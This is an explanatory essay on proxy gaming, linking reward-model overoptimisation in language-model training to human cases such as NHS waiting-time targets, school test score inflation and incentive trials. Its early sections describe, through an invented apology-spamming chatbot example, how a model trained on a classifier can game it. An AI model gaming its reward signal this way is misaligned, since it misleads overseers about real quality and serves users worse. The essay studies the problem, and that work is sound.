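# Proxy gaming when a learned classifier of good behaviour is the training signal

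## Proxies, gaming and classifiers used in training

Proxy gaming is behaviour that raises a score without a matching improvement in the quality the score is meant to measure. Social scientists have described it for about half a century, in schools, police forces, factories and central banks. The same problem can now arise in artificial intelligence, because developers train language models on scores from classifiers, which are programs that have learned from examples to recognise good behaviour such as honesty, harmlessness or helpfulness. A model trained this way may become more honest, or it may only become better at producing text that the classifier scores as honest.

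A well-known case comes from Kentucky's schools in the early 1990s. Pupils took a state test, an early relative of the tests later used to judge American schools, and samples of pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test whose results had few consequences. The two tests were meant to measure similar skills. *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reported a talk by the Harvard education researcher Daniel Koretz, who said that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on the national one. Koretz called the state gains "bogus".

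The case covers only two years. Kentucky's average on the national reading test later rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but Wise pointed out that the share of pupils excluded from the test also rose, from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent of the weighted sample.

A reading score can rise when reading does not, because a test samples only a small part of a subject. The sample is good evidence about the rest only while teachers treat the tested and untested parts alike. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) reviews ample evidence that schools under pressure moved time from untested subjects to tested ones, set practice tests, and taught strategies for particular types of question.

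### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's law

The usual name for this pattern, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, hoping to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a way of adding up cash and deposits) that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. Britain changed its system in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes running the new system as troublesome.

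By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust could explain some of this, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, commented on this at a conference in Sydney, saying that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". His own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes this as a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited empirical observation.

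Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits that wording to Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 paper on audit in British universities is now online as *'Improving ratings'* (2009). The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) had already extended the law beyond money and prices, with a paraphrase about statistics that are true when used for observation but false when used for control.

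Goodhart's remark is narrower than the popular version. He claimed that a relationship between two quantities tends to break down when a policymaker tries to exploit it. The money supply, for example, could stop predicting incomes while remaining an accurate count of money. The popular version covers measures in general and allows no exceptions. Taken literally, it implies that training on any classifier must ruin that classifier. The monetary evidence doesn't support a claim that strong.

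Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, reached a related view by studying government programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), he proposed what he called "pessimistic laws". He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Writers now treat this as a single law, but the plural is useful because it separates corruption of the indicator from corruption of the work being measured.

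Campbell's police example shows both kinds of corruption. Some American departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could distort this number by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the case. Plea bargaining could also corrupt justice itself, because a burglar could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal". He limited his laws to the American scene "at least", though he thought the Soviet literature on production quotas suggested the same pattern.

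### What counts as gaming

The target trait is the quality that someone wants, such as reading ability, public safety or honesty. The proxy is what they measure in its place, such as a test score, a clearance rate or a classifier's output. People use proxies because the trait is slow, expensive or impossible to observe directly. A proxy can work well for years if nobody has much reason to optimize for it.

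Measure fixation means pursuing the measure of success instead of the objective behind it. The economist Peter Smith listed it among the unintended consequences of performance measurement. Gaming means changing behaviour to raise the proxy in ways that do not serve the target trait. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana that involved both. Outside contractors were paid to teach struggling pupils based on gains in test scores, and they gamed the measure by teaching the answers to specific questions from the final test. They defended this by saying that the contract defined the goal as a higher score on that one test, which is an argument for measure fixation.

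People who game a measure usually do so deliberately, but a trained model can game a proxy without anything resembling an intention. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including any that score highly because of a flaw in the proxy, and this is enough to meet the definition of gaming.

### From labelled examples to a training signal

Developers collect answers from a language model and ask people to label them, either singly (for example, as polite or rude) or in pairs (which of the two is better). They then fit a classifier to the labels, adjusting its parameters until its scores match people's judgements as closely as possible, so that it can score text that no person has read.

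A classifier fitted to comparisons between answers is usually called a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), it is a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, the answer's score. The standard fitting rule converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent.

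The labels record which answer people preferred, but not why. Any feature that tends to accompany preferred answers can therefore raise the classifier's score, even if it didn't affect people's judgement.

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more probable and the others less probable. Over many rounds, the policy shifts towards whatever scores well, which makes the score the training signal.

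Best-of-n is a simpler method that leaves the policy unchanged. The model generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means more optimisation pressure towards a high proxy score.

Researchers often measure how far either method has moved the outputs from those of the starting model, usually with KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, or 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. In reinforcement learning, developers can subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score, a "KL penalty", to keep the policy close to the starting model. Gao and colleagues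 found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so researchers cannot use it to rank the pressure that different methods apply.

The same classifier can be used only as a filter, which blocks any answer that scores below a threshold and leaves the policy unchanged. If the filter wrongly passes 2 per cent of rude replies in testing, it should pass about 2 per cent in use, provided that people send similar requests, because nothing makes those particular replies more common. Training on the classifier's scores, by contrast, rewards rude replies that score highly by mistake and so makes them more common. The classifier's accuracy on the original examples is then no longer a guide to its accuracy on what the policy now writes.

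The difference is partly one of degree. If a filter passes nine answers in ten and the model tries again after each rejection, the outputs shift by a KL divergence of only 0.1. If it passes one answer in a thousand, they shift by 6.9, more than with best-of-1,000 sampling. Users who rephrase a request until something gets through are also searching for answers that pass the filter.

### A politeness classifier that credits apologies

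Suppose a shop wants its chatbot to be more polite when it refuses late refund requests. People label a batch of replies, and the polite ones mostly contain an apology. Hardly any reply has more than one or two, so the labels give no evidence that further apologies stop helping. The classifier trained on these labels adds points for each apology. The table below uses invented numbers to show what the chatbot's replies might look like before training, with the last column supplied by a new panel of people.

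| Reply | Share of replies | Classifier's score | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 60% | 2 | 2 |
| Courteous explanation, one apology | 37% | 5 | 5 |
| The same explanation, three apologies | 2.9% | 7 | 5.5 |
| Six apologies, no explanation | 0.1% | 9 | 3 |

The classifier agrees with the panel on 97 per cent of ordinary replies. Used as a filter with a threshold of 4, it would block the curt refusals and raise the panel's average from 3.2 to 5.0. The grovelling reply would make up one in 400 of the remaining replies.

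Best-of-n shows what happens as the pressure grows. The averages below follow directly from the shares in the first table.

| Replies drawn per customer | Average classifier score | Average panel score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 3.9 |

When four replies are sampled, they usually differ mainly in whether they are curt or courteous, and the classifier ranks them correctly. If a thousand are sampled, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one consists only of six apologies, and the classifier always ranks such a reply first.

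Reinforcement learning would have a similar result, by changing how often the policy gives each kind of reply. Early in training, courteous replies are already common, and they displace curt ones. Adding apologies then raises the score further. Once the policy happens to produce the grovelling reply, which scores 9, each further update can make that reply more common, until a customer who asks about a refund gets only an apology.

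### Three outcomes and the need for a gold standard

Between one draw and four, the proxy and the target trait rise together. Before rounding, the classifier's average goes up by about 1.6 points and the panel's by about 1.4, so the score is a reliable guide to the improvement. Between four draws and a hundred, the proxy rises more than the trait, which is called score inflation. Politeness still improves by a little under 0.6 points, but the classifier's average rises by about 2.2. From a hundred draws to a thousand, the proxy keeps rising while the trait falls, which is called overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in language models, but a given training run may stop well before the trait starts to fall.

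In school testing, Koretz used the term "score inflation" for gains on accountability tests that far outpace gains on low-stakes tests. *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* (Eduwonkette, 2008) quotes his description of it as the "dirty secret of high-stakes testing". Texas is a clear example. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-grade reading scores in 1994 and 1998, dividing each gain by the spread of pupils' scores to put the different tests on the same scale. Gains on the state test ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group, while gains on the national test were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Texan children did read somewhat better, as did children nationwide, but the state test made their progress look several times larger.

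The classifier's scores in the second table rise at every step. Someone who saw only those scores could not tell the outcomes apart or know that a hundred draws served customers better than a thousand. They would also need a gold standard, which is a better or independent measure of the trait that plays no part in training. The panel is the gold standard for the chatbot, and NAEP was the gold standard for Texas. The direction in which the gold standard moved is enough to detect overoptimisation. Distinguishing score inflation from a real improvement also requires comparing the sizes of the two changes on a common scale.

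Gold standards have faults too. Klein and colleagues noted that pupils may try less hard on a test with no stakes, though they expected this to stay fairly constant over time. Two tests may also cover different material, so that a gap between them partly reflects real learning that only one of them measures. The check can also be noisy. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that state tests overstated two-year national trends by an average of 0.05 standard deviations between 2009 and 2024. The national trends had a reliability of only 0.49, meaning that about half of the variation between states in those trends was error. Kentucky's slight dip is therefore better read as a lack of progress than as proof that children's reading got worse.

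The other difficulty is that human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model instead of people as their gold standard, which let them afford thousands of measurements but left open how closely people would have agreed with it. A developer who has a panel of human raters will be tempted to train on their ratings too. That may well produce a better classifier, but the ratings then become part of the proxy, so the developer needs a fresh set to check the next model.

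## Observational studies of organisations judged by a measure

Governments have published performance measures for hospitals, ambulance services and schools for decades, and these records let researchers see how people respond. Observational studies, in which researchers do not choose who faces a target, compare performance before and after a target comes in, or between places with and without one. The most useful studies also have a gold standard, such as a second test or a survey of patients.

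### Smith's eight unintended consequences

Much of this research uses categories from Smith's (1995) *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, which describes eight ways publishing such data can backfire. Smith did not argue against publishing it.

| Consequence | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Neglecting whatever nobody measures | Maternity managers concentrated on death rates around birth at the expense of other aspects of care |
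| Suboptimisation | Pursuing local goals at the expense of the whole organisation | Managers of benefit offices resisted new technology because retraining threatened their targets for settling claims quickly |
| Myopia | Pursuing short-term targets at the expense of later results | Maternity managers gave long-term outcomes less attention than before |
| Measure fixation | Pursuing the measure instead of the objective behind it | Hospitals worked to end waits of more than two years, but average waits appear to have lengthened |
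| Misrepresentation | Reporting false or misleading data | The official definition of a death around birth may have influenced how doctors recorded the timing of deaths |
| Misinterpretation | Drawing the wrong conclusion from the data | Officials blame a hospital for results that reflect poverty in its area |
| Gaming, in Smith's narrow sense | Holding back now to keep later targets easy | Soviet managers avoided very good results, which would have brought harder targets |
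| Ossification | Keeping old methods because the measures reward them | A hospital declines a new procedure in order to protect its current scores |

The examples about benefit offices and hospital waits are Smith's. The maternity examples come from an earlier study of his. *The NHS Performance Framework* (Goddard, Mannion and Smith, 1998) summarises that study and also discusses the Soviet managers and the effect of deprivation on hospital results. The ossification example comes from *Incentivizing performance in health care* (Li and Evans, 2022), a review of 41 papers.

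Measure fixation, misrepresentation and gaming are easy to confuse. Measure fixation concerns people's aims, while the other two concern their actions. Li and Evans define misrepresentation as the deliberate manipulation of data and gaming as the deliberate manipulation of behaviour. Their definition of gaming is broader than Smith's. Someone fixated on the measure may do either, or may just work hard at the wrong thing.

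*Can performance measures create undesired behaviors?* (IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2019) gives two American examples. In the 1990s the US Passport Office set a limit on how long people should stand in line, and its field offices reported meeting it. Staff at the New York office turned one visitor away at the entrance for not having an appointment. In 2014 some managers at veterans' hospitals, under pressure to meet a 14-day target for appointments, falsified records of patients' waiting times. A careful audit of waiting times would expose the hospitals' false records but not the passport office's practice, because the queue there may really have been short. The passport office is the closer parallel to ordinary classifier training, in which a model cannot edit its own scores.

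### English ambulance and emergency targets

In 2001 England's Department of Health began to publish annual star ratings for organisations in the National Health Service (NHS). Each rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score. Managers whose organisations did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production planning. They took three types of gaming from the Soviet case.

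A ratchet effect arises when officials base next year's target on this year's result. Managers who do very well now will face a harder target later, so they have a reason to hold back, which is what Smith meant by gaming. Alec Nove, an economist who studied Soviet industry, wrote that a wise director would fulfil 105 per cent of the plan but never 125 per cent. Research on NHS cost targets in the 1990s found clear ratchet effects.

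A threshold effect arises when the target is a pass mark. Organisations below the mark have a reason to improve, but those above it can let their performance slip. A common pass mark therefore encourages everyone to crowd around it, though it doesn't penalise organisations for doing well this year. Officials who try to prevent the crowding by basing each organisation's target on its past results tend to introduce that penalty, because good results this year lead to a harder target next year.

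Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something important that the target does not cover. Bevan and Hood also use the term for distorted reports of the measured output.

Bevan and Hood (2006) expected the amount of gaming to depend on who was being measured, and divided providers by motive. "Saints" disclose their own failures and "honest triers" do not hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but exploit the targets when they can, while "rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to conceal their actions. Targets can change the proportions of these types, because honest providers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Radnor (2008), in *Muddled, massaging, manœuvring or manipulated?*, instead classified gaming by its level (low or high) and its extent (internal or external), but acknowledged that a case may not fit neatly into one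 of the four resulting categories.

Since 1996 the government had wanted ambulances to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, before star ratings, some ambulance trusts (the local NHS bodies that run the service) managed only 40 per cent. The 75 per cent standard became a key target for their ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reported nearly 70 per cent.

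The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, then examined the distribution of individual response times. In an accurate record, the number of calls declines unevenly but gradually with each extra minute. A faster service would shift the whole distribution towards shorter times, with no reason for calls to cluster at the eight-minute limit. Some trusts had a spike there, which strongly implied that staff had reclassified responses of between eight and nine minutes as under eight. The inspectorate found evidence of these "corrections" in a third of trusts.

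Shifting recorded times to just inside the target can add only the responses that narrowly missed it, so the largest reported gains probably had other causes as well. Some may have come from faster ambulances and others from loose definitions. Trusts differed on when the clock started, and they classed anywhere from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent of emergency calls as life-threatening. There were also strong allegations that some trusts had moved depots from rural areas to towns, which would improve average performance but leave rural patients waiting longer. The spike is good evidence that the trusts concerned inflated their scores, but we can't tell from it whether their patients got help sooner than before.

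Emergency departments had four hours to treat patients and discharge or admit them. The National Audit Office reported that the share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, even though more people were using the service. It also found that shorter stays had increased patients' satisfaction.

Patient surveys support the reported improvement in waiting times, but they show fewer patients treated within four hours than the official figures do. In 2002/03 official figures showed 139 of 158 hospital trusts treating 90 per cent of patients within four hours, while only 69 per cent of surveyed patients reported a stay that short. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the patients' figure was 77 per cent, so the gap was still around 20 percentage points. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but hospital record-keeping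 cannot easily explain the rise in their own reports.

The British Medical Association's surveys found that, to meet the target, many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when officials measured performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. To meet a separate target, that emergency patients should get a bed within 12 hours, some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

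Emergency-department times also peaked at the four-hour limit, though less sharply than ambulance times. The King's Fund, a health-policy charity, cited an official analysis from 2009 in which 66 per cent of patients admitted to a ward left the emergency department in the last ten minutes before the deadline, compared with 21 per cent of all patients. The peak could mean that staff hurried patients who would otherwise have waited five hours, which was the purpose of the target, or that they let patients who could have left after two hours wait until nearly four. Staff may also have admitted some patients mainly to meet the deadline.

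In the most serious case in Bevan and Hood's evidence, an eye clinic at a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to the hospital's incident records, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, which is likely to be an underestimate. For these patients, meeting the target was overoptimisation, because the measured waits improved while the care they needed got worse.

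Bevan and Hood concluded that a "significant minority" of organisations gamed their targets, with estimates ranging from 7 to 33 per cent. The 33 per cent is the share of ambulance trusts with corrected response times. The 7 per cent comes from spot checks on waiting lists at 41 hospital trusts, where the Audit Commission found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Nobody had systematically audited the data, so these figures are weak evidence about the NHS as a whole.

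### Hospital waits in England and Scotland

The star ratings also included targets for planned treatment, such as hip replacements. In 2000 the English government announced that no patient should wait more than 18 months for admission by March 2001. The limit was then to fall in steps to six months by December 2005. By March 2003 English hospitals reported that virtually nobody was waiting more than a year, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

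*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimated the effect of the targets by comparing the change in England with the change in Scotland over the same period, so that influences common to both would cancel out. The two countries had the same health policy before 1999. Scotland then kept a 12-month guarantee, later reduced to nine months, but did not publish each hospital's waiting times or threaten managers who missed the limit. The study also compared English hospitals under different amounts of pressure.

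They found that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by considerably more. English hospitals treated more patients for planned care, with no apparent reduction in emergency care. They did not find that hospitals had reordered their lists to treat patients close to the limit first. Quality of care did not fall on the measures they examined, and it rose on some.

Hospitals kept a deferred list for patients who were not medically ready for surgery or could not attend, and time on this list did not count towards the target. A hospital could therefore improve its figures by moving patients to this list or removing them from the waiting list altogether. Propper and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of manipulation, but concluded from their quality measures that neither had harmed patients' health.

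The proxy and the target trait improved together here, although the manipulation may have exaggerated the gain somewhat. One reason may be that the two were so close, since patients want shorter waits for their own sake, whereas a school test stands in for a much larger body of knowledge. Propper and colleagues also suggested that targets may work better where almost everyone agrees that performance needs to improve.

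The emergency-department target has a similar defence. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, analysed data from all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. They looked for gaming and effort substitution, the diversion of effort away from unmeasured work. Waiting times fell sharply, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful effects critics had predicted. This is another case in which the proxy and the trait improved together.

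That finding does not refute the reports of patients held in ambulances. Bevan and Hood drew on inspections, official inquiries and doctors' surveys, which are good at discovering particular abuses but poor at measuring their total harm. An analysis of 155 trusts measures the overall effect better, but a practice confined to a few hospitals may hardly change the average. Bevan himself thought the benefits were real. He answered no in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009), part of a debate in the British Medical Journal.

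### Surgeons' report cards and the choice of patients

A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating on healthier patients, without altering any records. The problem is acute because deaths are rare. At the rate of about 2 per cent that Bevan and Hood cite, a surgeon who performs 100 operations a year would expect two deaths, and one more death would raise the rate by half.

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on coronary bypass surgery. Statisticians adjusted the death rates for risk by comparing the number of patients who died with the number expected to die given their recorded illnesses. New York's adjusted death rate fell notably, and supporters credited the report cards. Goddard and colleagues describe two objections. Hospitals had begun to record more risk factors, which lowers the adjusted rate even if the same number of patients die. Massachusetts,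 which published no such data, also had a similar decline.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, examined whether surgeons had also changed whom they treated. They used Medicare records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states without report cards. They measured prior illness partly by how much hospital care patients had needed in the year before.

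The researchers followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, as well as patients who had a bypass. If they had studied only bypass patients, a surgeon who turned away sicker patients would have seemed to achieve better results. Turning patients away could not improve the results of the heart attack group, because surgeons have little influence over who has a heart attack.

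Bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients after the report cards appeared. Among heart-attack patients as a whole, costs rose and outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run. This is overoptimisation, although outcomes worsened relative to those in other states and may not have declined in absolute terms. The study also could not rule out later benefits, such as hospitals learning from their results.

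### Narrow gains and altered answers in Chicago

The Kentucky and Texas studies compared scores on state tests with scores on a national test, but they did not show what would have happened without accountability. *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (Jacob, 2005) provides a better comparison. In 1996–97 Chicago introduced a policy under which schools with very low reading scores could be put on probation and pupils in certain grades needed a minimum score to move up. Jacob, an economist, followed individual pupils' results and compared them with earlier trends in the city and with other large Midwestern districts.

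Maths and reading scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply, but among younger pupils the policy did not improve scores on a separate low-stakes state test. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from greater effort by pupils. Teachers also placed more children in special education, held some back before the policy required it, and spent less time on science and social studies.

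Some teachers also cheated. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched Chicago's test records from the 1990s for classrooms where a teacher or administrator had probably altered pupils' answers. They looked for unlikely patterns of answers, such as an identical run of correct answers on many pupils' sheets, combined with a large jump in scores that disappeared the following year. Good teaching can also produce a large jump, but pupils should keep much of what they have learned when they move to another classroom.

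Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. In 2002 Chicago school officials helped them test their method of detecting cheating by retesting more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions. Scores fell sharply in the classes that the method had flagged as suspicious. Classes with equally large gains but no suspicious answers kept those gains, as did randomly chosen classes.

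The retest, used as the gold standard, showed that scores in the flagged classes were inflated and that much of the reported learning had never happened. In the high-scoring classes without suspicious answers, which were in the same city and under the same policy and test, both the proxy and the trait had improved.

### Missing controls and hidden gaming

*Holding accountability to account* cites a 1938 book on municipal services, which concluded that nobody could tell whether differences between cities reflected effort and competence or different conditions. Modern studies compare changes over time instead of levels, which removes any fixed difference between places. They still have to assume that both places would have changed in the same way without the policy. If England had increased hospital spending faster than Scotland, for example, some of the 13-day improvement might be due to the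 extra spending. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning the incentive by chance.

The gap between a proxy and the target trait can widen without gaming. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) describes a Dutch case in which the share of crimes solved by the police, known as the clearance rate, fell while the number of offenders they arrested and prosecuted rose. This was partly because police were arresting more people in groups, for offences such as vandalism, and three arrests for a single offence solve only one crime. The clearance rate had become a worse measure because crime had changed, and it understated police performance.

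Gaming can also leave no trace. Ambulance staff who changed every late arrival to exactly eight minutes would create an obvious spike in the data, which they could avoid by spreading the false times between five and eight minutes. A teacher who corrected a few scattered answers would also be hard to detect. The estimates of a third of ambulance trusts and 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms therefore mostly reflect cruder gaming. Similarly, a finding of no harm covers only the harms that researchers thought to measure and had data on.

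These studies can't show how common gaming is in general. Li and Evans found that published papers most often reported measure fixation, tunnel vision, misrepresentation and gaming. But when they analysed interviews with 147 people involved in cancer and kidney care in Ontario, the most prominent complaints were about administrative work, unfair assessment, low morale and conflicting priorities. Researchers may write about gaming because it is interesting. Staff may be reluctant to admit to it, and the interviewer in Ontario worked for the agency that ran the performance system.

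People may also change their behaviour once they know how investigators detect gaming. Bevan and Hood illustrate this with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. An inquiry found that a statistical check on deaths in general practices, applied to historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known the check's threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths in his practice below it.

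Bevan and Hood therefore proposed making assessment less predictable by revealing some details of how officials measured performance only afterwards, and by sending inspectors on random visits. They also wanted independent auditors to check the underlying data. But the government's replacement for the star ratings at the time relied more on self-assessment and existing data, and less on hospital visits.

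## Randomised trials and laboratory experiments with people

If a school district invites teachers to volunteer for performance pay, the volunteers' pupils may do better because the pay improved the teaching or because better teachers volunteered. The second explanation is plausible, since Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found that Indian teachers who had said beforehand that they supported performance pay went on to get better results from their pupils.

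Random assignment separates the effect of an incentive from existing differences between teachers. When a lottery decides which schools get the incentive, both groups should contain about the same mix of keen and reluctant teachers, so any later difference too large to be chance is an effect of the incentive. But the lottery can't show whether a higher score means more learning, so a trial still needs a gold standard, as the observational studies of schools and hospitals did.

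### Three trials with teachers

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied prizes for Kenyan primary schools whose pupils did well in district exams. Muralidharan and Sundararaman tested cash bonuses for gains in maths and language in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) tested paying teachers for attendance at single-teacher village schools in Rajasthan, which closed when the teacher was absent.

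| | Kenya | Andhra Pradesh | Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with the incentive | 50 | 200 | 57 |
| Comparison schools | 50 | 100 | 56 |
| Proxy | School's average in district exams, with very low marks for absent pupils | Average gain in maths and language tests | Days with valid photographs of the teacher and pupils |
| Reward | Household goods worth 21–43% of a month's salary, for about half the schools | Cash, on average about 3% of a year's salary | 50 rupees for each day after the tenth, on top of 500 a month |
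| Effect on what the scheme paid for | +0.22 standard deviations in year two | +0.22 standard deviations after two years | Absence 21 percentage points lower |
| Effect on results outside the scheme | Separate exam: close to zero | Science +0.11, social studies +0.18 standard deviations | Test scores +0.17 standard deviations after a year |

The Kenyan and Andhra Pradesh schemes each raised their proxies by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 59th percentile. However, much less of the Kenyan gain came from learning.

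The Dutch charity that designed the Kenyan scheme worried that teachers would encourage weak pupils to drop out, so it gave every absent pupil zero for the English essay and 15 out of 100 in each other subject, less than a pupil could expect from guessing. Teachers therefore benefited from getting more pupils to sit the exams, which cost about $2 to take and which many enrolled pupils missed. By the second year, exam participation was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools, although the dropout rate had not changed.

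Glewwe and colleagues calculated that this extra participation accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in scores under the prize formula. By their figures, getting one more average pupil to sit the exams added about 25 marks per subject to the school's total. The scheme raised the marks of pupils who took the exams by less than two, so a school would have needed that improvement from about 15 pupils to match the gain from one extra pupil taking the exams.

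The remaining third came from higher marks, which rose by about 0.14 standard deviations on the district exams. On the charity's own exam, which did not count towards the prizes, the second-year difference was close to zero. This looks like score inflation, but the gap between the two exam results was not statistically significant, and Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out a moderate gain in learning.

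Other evidence also suggested that the gains were narrow. The district exams were almost entirely multiple choice, while the charity's second-year exam mostly required pupils to fill in an answer. Pupils from the prize schools improved more on the harder multiple-choice questions in the charity's exam than on the others, perhaps because teachers had told them never to leave a blank. That comparison rests on only four multiple-choice questions. Schools also held more test-preparation sessions, but teachers missed about as many days as before. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but their pupils' reports did not support this.

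In Andhra Pradesh, the researchers designed the teacher bonus scheme to discourage gaming. They based bonuses on the average gain of all pupils, so that teachers had no reason to focus on those near a pass mark. In the first year, a pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, and in the second year as having lost five percentage points. A class whose results fell did not get an easier target the next year. External teams ran the tests and checked pupils' identities, and the researchers disqualified teachers or schools in two cases of cheating.

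After two years, scores had risen by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. Pupils improved about as much on new questions as on questions from earlier tests, which teachers could have drilled. They also improved on "conceptual" questions, which tested familiar skills in an unfamiliar way. These questions counted towards the bonus, so they were part of the proxy and not a gold standard, but the gains on them show that pupils had learned more than how to repeat textbook exercises.

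The tests in science and social studies are a better check, because teachers earned no bonuses for them. In the first year, schools heard about these tests only a week in advance. Pupils in the bonus schools did better in both subjects, and their progress in maths and language explained almost all of the advantage. Muralidharan and Sundararaman concluded that teachers had done nothing different in the unpaid subjects. Pupils had apparently become better at learning them, mainly because their language skills had improved. The trial had no separate unpaid test of maths or language, so it can't show how much of the gain in those subjects was inflated, but real learning must account for a good part of it.

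The Rajasthan scheme paid teachers for photographed attendance, which is further removed from learning. Before the trial, teachers were absent on 44 per cent of days. Seva Mandir, the charity that ran the schools, gave each teacher in the incentive group a camera with a tamper-proof clock, and a pupil photographed the class at the start and end of the day. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Teachers in the comparison schools received a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

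The researchers also sent someone to every school once a month, unannounced, to get a reliable measure of attendance. Over 30 months, these visitors found teachers absent 21 per cent of the time in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the others. Duflo and colleagues also used the visits to check how often teachers had cheated the camera. They had both a visit and camera data for 1,337 school days, and on 54 of them (4 per cent) the teacher had valid photographs but was missing in the middle of the day.

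Visitors who found a school open were as likely to see teaching in progress in the camera schools as in the comparison schools, which suggests that teachers were not just turning up and doing nothing. Pupils in the camera schools therefore received about 30 per cent more days of instruction, and a year into the scheme their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. Teachers were not paid for test scores, so the higher scores are good evidence that the target trait improved along with the proxy.

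The payment rule did create a threshold effect like those in the English health targets. Bonuses started after the tenth day worked in a month, so a teacher who had worked only five days by late in the month could no longer earn one. These teachers became more likely to turn up when the new month began, while attendance did not rise similarly among those who had already passed ten days.

### Output and defects in Chinese factories

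Gaming is simpler to study in factories than in schools, where there are many ways to teach well and many ways to raise a score. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered factory workers in China bonuses for producing more and secretly measured the quality of what they made.

The figures that follow come from the study's 2015 draft. It covered 126 workers who did simple jobs such as packaging at five firms making clocks, alarms and satellite-navigation devices. Managers recorded how much each person produced but inspected no more than 5 per cent of the goods, without noting who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who worked out of the workers' sight and checked every item. Each worker spent about a day with the bonus and a day without it, in random order.

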